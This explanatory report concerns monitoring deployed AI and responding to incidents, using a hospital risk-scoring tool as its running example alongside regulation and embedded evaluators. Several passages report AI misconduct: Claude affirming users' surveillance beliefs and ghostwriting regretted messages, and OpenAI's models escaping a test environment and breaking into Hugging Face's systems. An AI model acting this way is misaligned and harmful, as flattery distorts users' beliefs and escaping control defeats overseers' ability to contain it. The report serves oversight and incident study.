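| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
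| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

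In some conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and advised them on timing, and users came back for the next message. Some later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development. Because software made up about 40% of all use, an overall average would understate the risk in subjects such as health. The hospital's chatbot would belong to one of the riskier categories.

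User ratings were misleading here too. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering one. This fits what happened at OpenAI, although users may also have had good reasons to want a decision made for them.

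The rates are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. But a grader that called moderate cases severe would pass that test, which is far too coarse for events this rare. If the grader wrongly rated just one in 2,000 other conversations as severely distorting, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.076%. The published margins of error cover only random sampling error. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which pushes the rates down.

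For the same reason, the figures for actual harm may not be a minimum. The researchers think the figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. That is plausible, but it depends on the grader rarely reporting harm that did not occur.

In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Repeating the study each year on random samples, with the same grader, would keep changes in who leaves feedback from affecting the trend.

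### Life outside the chat

A chatbot transcript ends when the person stops typing, so it does not show what they do next. Suppose a hospital's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that chest pain after an operation is normal. The patient may ignore the advice and call an ambulance, ask a relative who is a nurse, or stay at home and die, and the transcript is the same in each case. If the chatbot gives harmful advice in 128 conversations a month, the number of people harmed could be anywhere from none to 128, and grading the transcripts cannot narrow that range.

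Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining single conversations, so they could not see whether someone was becoming more dependent over months or also used another company's chatbot. Benefits are just as hard to see, since a person who got good advice and recovered has no reason to report back.

Researchers also cannot use transcripts to separate a chatbot's effects on its users from the characteristics of the people it attracts. One conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, but many of these people may have been in crisis before they opened the app. Talking to Claude could have helped or harmed them. Measuring its effect requires comparing them with similar people who did not use it, through one of the causal designs described earlier.

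The hospital is in a better position than Anthropic to do this. It could offer the chatbot first to a randomly chosen half of the patients going home. After a week, it could call a sample from both halves, as Penda did in Nairobi, and compare how many had returned to the emergency department. With patients' consent, it could also read the conversations of those who returned. The provider of a general chatbot has no such records of its users' lives, and most people would not want it to collect them.

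### Assessors inside the companies

Providers hold most of the evidence about general-purpose systems, and the accounts of the 2025 failures came from the companies responsible. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies to check their safety claims. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these "embedded" evaluators should be able to observe training and decisions and talk to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

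Anthropic gave the most extensive access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like" access and would publish its results. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

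METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still disclose the removal and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest partly on unpublished evidence, and they have to trust METR's reading of it.

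METR also used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If two well-informed groups can look at the same models and disagree about whether they have crossed a threshold in a monitoring plan, the threshold is too vague to trigger action reliably.

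OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms, which differ in length and scope.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
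| Access | Limited access across training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Public reports, including the limits of its access | Its own report, after OpenAI has seen it and requested any redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power and workspace and must approve the staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not hear about problems it finds in those models, however serious. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's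 board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September, after details emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

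The objection about employees is strong. At OpenAI in April 2025, the most useful evidence was a few testers' feeling that something was off. An assessor who saw only the test results and A/B figures would probably have approved the update.

These projects mostly examine what models can do and whether the companies' own tests and safeguards can be trusted. None of the published plans includes measuring how chatbots affect their users. A hospital can use the assessors' reports when choosing a provider, but it will still have to sample its own patients' conversations and find out what happened to those patients afterwards.

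## Responding to what monitoring finds

When a measurement crosses its threshold, responders confirm that the measurement is sound, judge how serious the problem is and how many people it affects, and contain the harm. They then find the cause, fix it, check that the fix worked, tell those affected, and update the risk record and the monitoring plan. The order can change. If patients may be in danger, staff should contain the harm before they try to explain it.

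### What has to be ready

During an emergency, an organisation cannot arrange to have an earlier version of the system, a way to work without it, or someone with authority to stop it. The hospital has already specified in its plan who can stop the tool.

To restore an earlier version, the team needs the old model, its cut-off, its settings and the software that prepares its data, all saved together, because an old model that receives inputs in a new format can fail in new ways. The supplier often holds these, so the contract should specify how quickly it must restore them and who may request this at night. Twice a year, the hospital can have the old version restored on a test copy and rerun some stored cases. If the scores don't match the stored ones, the hospital cannot count on a rollback.

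Suspending an AI system requires enough staff to work without it. The hospital's nurses still do ordinary rounds, but a lender that once had 30 people reading applications and now has three could hardly suspend its credit model without suspending lending. NIST also advises organisations to consider what else a shutdown would affect. For example, if a second tool plans nurses' rounds from the risk scores, it might stop too, or keep using last week's scores.

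### From alarm to closure

An alarm can result from chance or from data problems, such as outcome data that arrived late or a report that counted some patients twice. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 50% about once a year, the hospital's four-weekly check would detect nearly every fall. It would also raise a chance alarm about once every four years, so about four in five alarms would be real. Responders should therefore treat an alarm as real until they find otherwise, and set a time limit for deciding, such as one working day.

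Severity depends on how badly the problem hurts each person and whether the harm is reversible, while reach depends on how many people it affects and how long it has lasted. A software fault may affect every hospital that runs the same version, so it makes sense to call the supplier on the first day. Staff can also use these judgements to decide how long containment can wait while they look for the cause.

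Before changing anything, staff should save the logs, the version number and the settings, because a restart or a rollback can destroy the evidence. They can then list everything that changed shortly before the problem began and undo one change at a time on a copy of the system until the problem disappears.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk from Carnegie Mellon University, Turri (2026) points out that failures depend heavily on the setting and data, and that their causes are hard to work out from a system's visible behaviour. Failures can arise at many points in a system's life, and Turri's examples include retraining and the response to an earlier incident. Because a repair can itself cause a failure, it needs the same controls as any other change.

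For each change, the hospital records the reason, the test results, who approved it and how to undo it. Staff make one change at a time where they can, because two changes in the same week make it hard to tell which one caused a new problem. In an emergency they may act first, but should complete the record within a day.

The analyst checks a repair by rerunning the cases that failed, along with a larger set that the system used to handle well. The hospital can then restore the system on one ward before restoring it everywhere. A repair meant for a small group of patients will take longer to confirm than one that affects everyone.

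Staff need to know about the fault at once, because they are still acting on the output. Patients whose care may have suffered should learn what happened, what it could mean for them and whom to ask. NIST suggests recording how people found the error, which incidents it led to, whether it has been fixed and how to get the fix to everyone affected. One named person closes the case and sets a date to review it. If a nurse noticed the problem before monitoring detected it, the monitoring plan probably needs a new measurement.

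### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The tool still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | Hides a fault that is still there |
| Add human review | Reviewers can recognise the errors and have time to look | Reviewers approve everything |
| Restrict use | The failure affects one ward, group or task | The excluded people get nothing in its place |
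| Roll back | The problem began with an update | An old fault returns |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and reliable outcomes exist | The new model learns from distorted records |
| Suspend | The harm is serious and staff can work without the tool | Patients lose whatever benefit remains |
| Retire | No affordable repair exists, or the tool brings no benefit | People still depend on it |

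Changing the threshold is quick and easy to reverse, and it is suitable when the organisation's capacity changes, such as during a shortage of nurses. If the scores have become too extreme, recalibration is better because it rescales them without changing the model.

Reviewing flags removes false alarms but doesn't help the patients the tool misses. If a tool raises 200 flags in a week and misses 40 patients, a doctor who spends 15 minutes on each flag would need 50 hours to review them all and would not see any of the missed patients. If the problem is low sensitivity, someone has to review unflagged patients.

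Restricting use can leave the excluded patients worse off. Suppose the tool catches only 40% of deteriorations among patients who speak little English. If the hospital stops using it for them, it needs to add extra rounds, or they lose even that 40%.

Rollback is usually the fastest repair after a bad update, though OpenAI's reversal of its ChatGPT update still took about a day. But it can also remove fixes. If last month's version of a clinical model raised sensitivity for patients who speak little English from 40% to 60%, returning to an earlier version would undo that improvement. Before a rollback, someone should read the record of every fix made since the earlier version and decide how to manage without each one.

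Retraining is too slow to contain harm because collecting records of 800 deteriorations under the new conditions takes eight weeks. Nurses' responses to the flags may also have distorted those records. After retraining, the hospital needs a new baseline, and the supplier may need a regulator's approval unless an authorised change plan covers the new version.

Suspending the tool can harm patients, because it may still be preventing some deteriorations. By the earlier estimate, it prevents about 12 a week when it catches 60 of 100. If its sensitivity fell to 40%, it would still prevent about eight. Suspending it would help only if nurses relied on it so heavily that the patients it missed suffered more than eight additional deteriorations a week. A hospital can make this comparison if it has measured how its staff work without the tool. Otherwise it has to guess, and should probably suspend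 the tool if it has reason to think that nurses have stopped looking for unflagged patients.

Retirement is appropriate when a system reaches the end of its life or when no feasible repair would make it meet legal requirements. If an organisation cannot bring a system back into service, NIST advises keeping its components. The hospital would need them and the logs to answer a complaint that arrived a year later.

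### The hospital's 320 flags

On Monday the analyst sees that the tool flagged 320 patients last week instead of the usual 200. The plan allows two working days to find the cause.

The analyst first checks the count and finds that the tool scored 2,000 patients, once each. If it had scored 3,200, then 320 flags would have been the usual 10%.

The remaining explanations for the model's failure predict different things. A new version may be faulty, or the model may misjudge a new kind of patient, such as those whose surgeons have adopted a painkiller that harmlessly raises the heart rate.

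| Check | Sicker patients | Changed laboratory unit | Faulty new version | Misjudged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun 500 stored cases | Same scores | Same scores | Different scores | Same scores |
| When the rise began | Over days or weeks | At one moment | At the update | When the new patients or treatment arrived |
| Which inputs changed | Several, including bedside readings | One blood test from one laboratory | None | Those the new treatment affects |
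| Where the extra flags are | Wherever the illness is | Among one laboratory's patients | Most wards | Among the new kind of patient |
| Deteriorations in the week | About 328 | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Real cases in a sample of 20 flags | About 12 | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |

The first four checks take a few hours. The last two need outcomes, which take three days, but flags from early last week are already old enough. If patients are sicker in the usual way, about 197 of the 320 flags (62%) should be real. Under the other explanations, the share is roughly 20%. A doctor can therefore test whether sicker patients are the explanation by reading the notes of 20 flagged patients and checking whether at least eight were real cases. This rule would be wrong at most about 3% of the time. The doctor should count patients whom nurses rescued in time as real cases, because otherwise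 successful rescues would look like false alarms.

Suppose the stored cases get the same scores as before, so the tool's version has not changed. Nearly all the extra flags belong to 133 patients whose blood went to a second laboratory. Until last Monday that laboratory's typical creatinine result was 0.9, and since then it has been about 80. The laboratory confirms that it switched from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. The tool has been treating healthy kidneys as failing and has flagged all 133 patients, when it would normally flag about 13 of them.

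The clinical lead turns off the tool's flags for the 133 patients, because nurses learn nothing from a flag that appears for everyone in the group. Nurses make extra rounds to see these patients instead, and flags stay on for the other 1,867. An IT specialist then adds a conversion for the second laboratory. When the analyst reruns last week's data with the conversion, the tool flags 13 of the 133 patients and 200 overall, so the lead turns the flags back on for the 133. Over the following week, the total number of flagged patients should be between about 174 and 226, the range that chance alone would usually produce.

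Raising the cut-off until the tool flagged only 200 patients would have been a bad mistake. The 133 patients with false creatinine values would have kept their flags, because those values put them at the top of the list. The other 1,867 patients would have received only 67 flags instead of their usual 187.

A hospital that monitored only sensitivity would have missed the fault or even mistaken it for an improvement. Because the tool flagged every patient from the second laboratory, it caught about three more of the week's deteriorating patients. Sensitivity rose from 60% to about 63%, but precision fell to about 20%.

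The case stays open because nurses had 60% more flags to answer last week and may have reached some patients late. The analyst checks response times, and a doctor reads the notes of correctly flagged patients who waited more than 30 minutes. The hospital tells the ward staff and any patient whom the delay may have harmed what happened. It also tells the supplier, because other hospitals may use the same laboratory. It adds a daily check of each laboratory's units and ranges to the plan and asks both laboratories to announce changes in advance.

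The other findings would have led to different decisions:

- **Sicker patients.** The hospital leaves the tool alone and brings in more nurses. If it can't find enough, nurses see the patients with the highest scores first. The analyst keeps the old baseline, because an epidemic is a poor standard for an ordinary month.
- **A faulty new version.** The hospital saves the evidence and has the supplier roll back, after checking which fixes it will lose.
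- **Misjudged patients.** The hospital hides flags for patients on the new painkiller and gives them extra rounds while the supplier retrains the model with the drug as an input. If the supplier cannot make that work, and the new drug becomes standard, the hospital should retire the tool.

### Duties to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a consultation draft with some examples still to be filled in, explains how the Commission would apply this duty.

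An incident is serious if a system's failure leads directly or indirectly to a person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrong score that misleads a doctor can count as an indirect cause. The draft limits the last category to significant, large-scale interference with rights, such as a credit model that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

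The provider must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The first report may be incomplete. Under the draft, a deployer has 24 hours to tell the provider, and must take over the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

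For medical devices such as the hospital's tool, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and medical device law governs reports of deaths and injuries. If the tool missed a patient who then died, the report would go through the medical device system. If it consistently missed patients who speak little English, Article 73 might apply. A hospital where five such patients deteriorate a week could hardly show that the problem was large in scale, but the supplier could, using data from all its customers.

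Article 73 can also conflict with quick repairs. Until the provider has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples of alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edited logs, so a rollback could count as one. Hiding the flags from staff probably would not count, as long as the system and its logs stay intact. A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping an exact copy of the faulty system and calling the authorities before it rolls back.

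As with Article 72, the start date is uncertain. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 amendment kept the existing dates for duties it did not specifically address, which supports a start in August 2026. However, enforcement is unlikely before the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect.

Two US states have reporting laws for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

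| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities in the country of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
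| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither state's law covers the hospital's scoring tool. Both could cover the model behind the hospital's chatbot, but if a patient followed bad advice from the chatbot, that would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

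The EU separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU. Regulators evidently did not have a full count from the companies' reports.

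### NIST's workshop on incidents

More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 about managing AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, announced the resulting report, IR 8621. The report's title uses the US government's new term for AI.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its guidance on cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), to cover attacks on AI. Malfunctions are harder to fit into that approach. After an attack, a team can often restore the system to its earlier state, but a model that has always missed one group of patients has no good earlier state to return to.

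IR 8621 examines gaps in how well organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST lists several areas for further work: helping model developers prepare, monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In spring 2025, practitioners had asked NIST who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, and eighteen months later NIST still listed that question as future work. The recommendations on misuse and malfunction will concentrate on national security and public safety, so they may offer little help to companies with other problems, such as a hiring tool that has started to reject good candidates.

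Speakers differed in emphasis on incident reporting. Turri proposed compulsory federal collection of incident reports, with an anonymous channel for engineers, partly modelled on aviation. A public register of AI systems could link each report to the system's history. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The EU largely addresses the concern by accepting incomplete first reports. The forum also warned, more persuasively, that a duty to report does not give an organisation the ability to respond.

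### Harm that produces no incident

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a particular event and connecting it to the system. Gradual harm often produces no such event. Suppose the tool's sensitivity slips from 60% to 55%, so that it misses 45 deteriorating patients a week instead of 40. If one missed patient in ten comes to serious harm, the average number seriously harmed rises from 4 a week to 4.5. These patients look like the ones the tool missed when it was working normally, so nobody can tell which of them the decline harmed.

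This creates a problem for any rule that depends on what caused a harm. The European Commission treats a failure as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. It defines a malfunction partly as performing worse than the provider has stated. If the provider stated a sensitivity of 60%, 40 of the 45 misses are within specification. The chance that the decline caused any particular miss is five in 45, or about 11%.

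Counting cases would not help one hospital much either. Even if staff reported every serious harm, the yearly total would rise from about 208 to 234, and chance alone could easily move it by 28 in either direction. The hospital's own sensitivity figures would show the decline fairly clearly after eight weeks. If a hundred hospitals pooled their reports, the total would rise from 20,800 to 23,400, far more than chance could explain. That is an argument for Turri's shared collection, but the total could rise just as much if staff began filing reports more readily.

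Reporting rules also leave out small harms by design. The Commission reasonably says that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action, but the filter means that harms like the short extra wait for pain relief will never appear in an incident database. Medical device law partly fills this gap. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. A maker can detect such an increase only if it has a baseline and hospitals keep sending it data.
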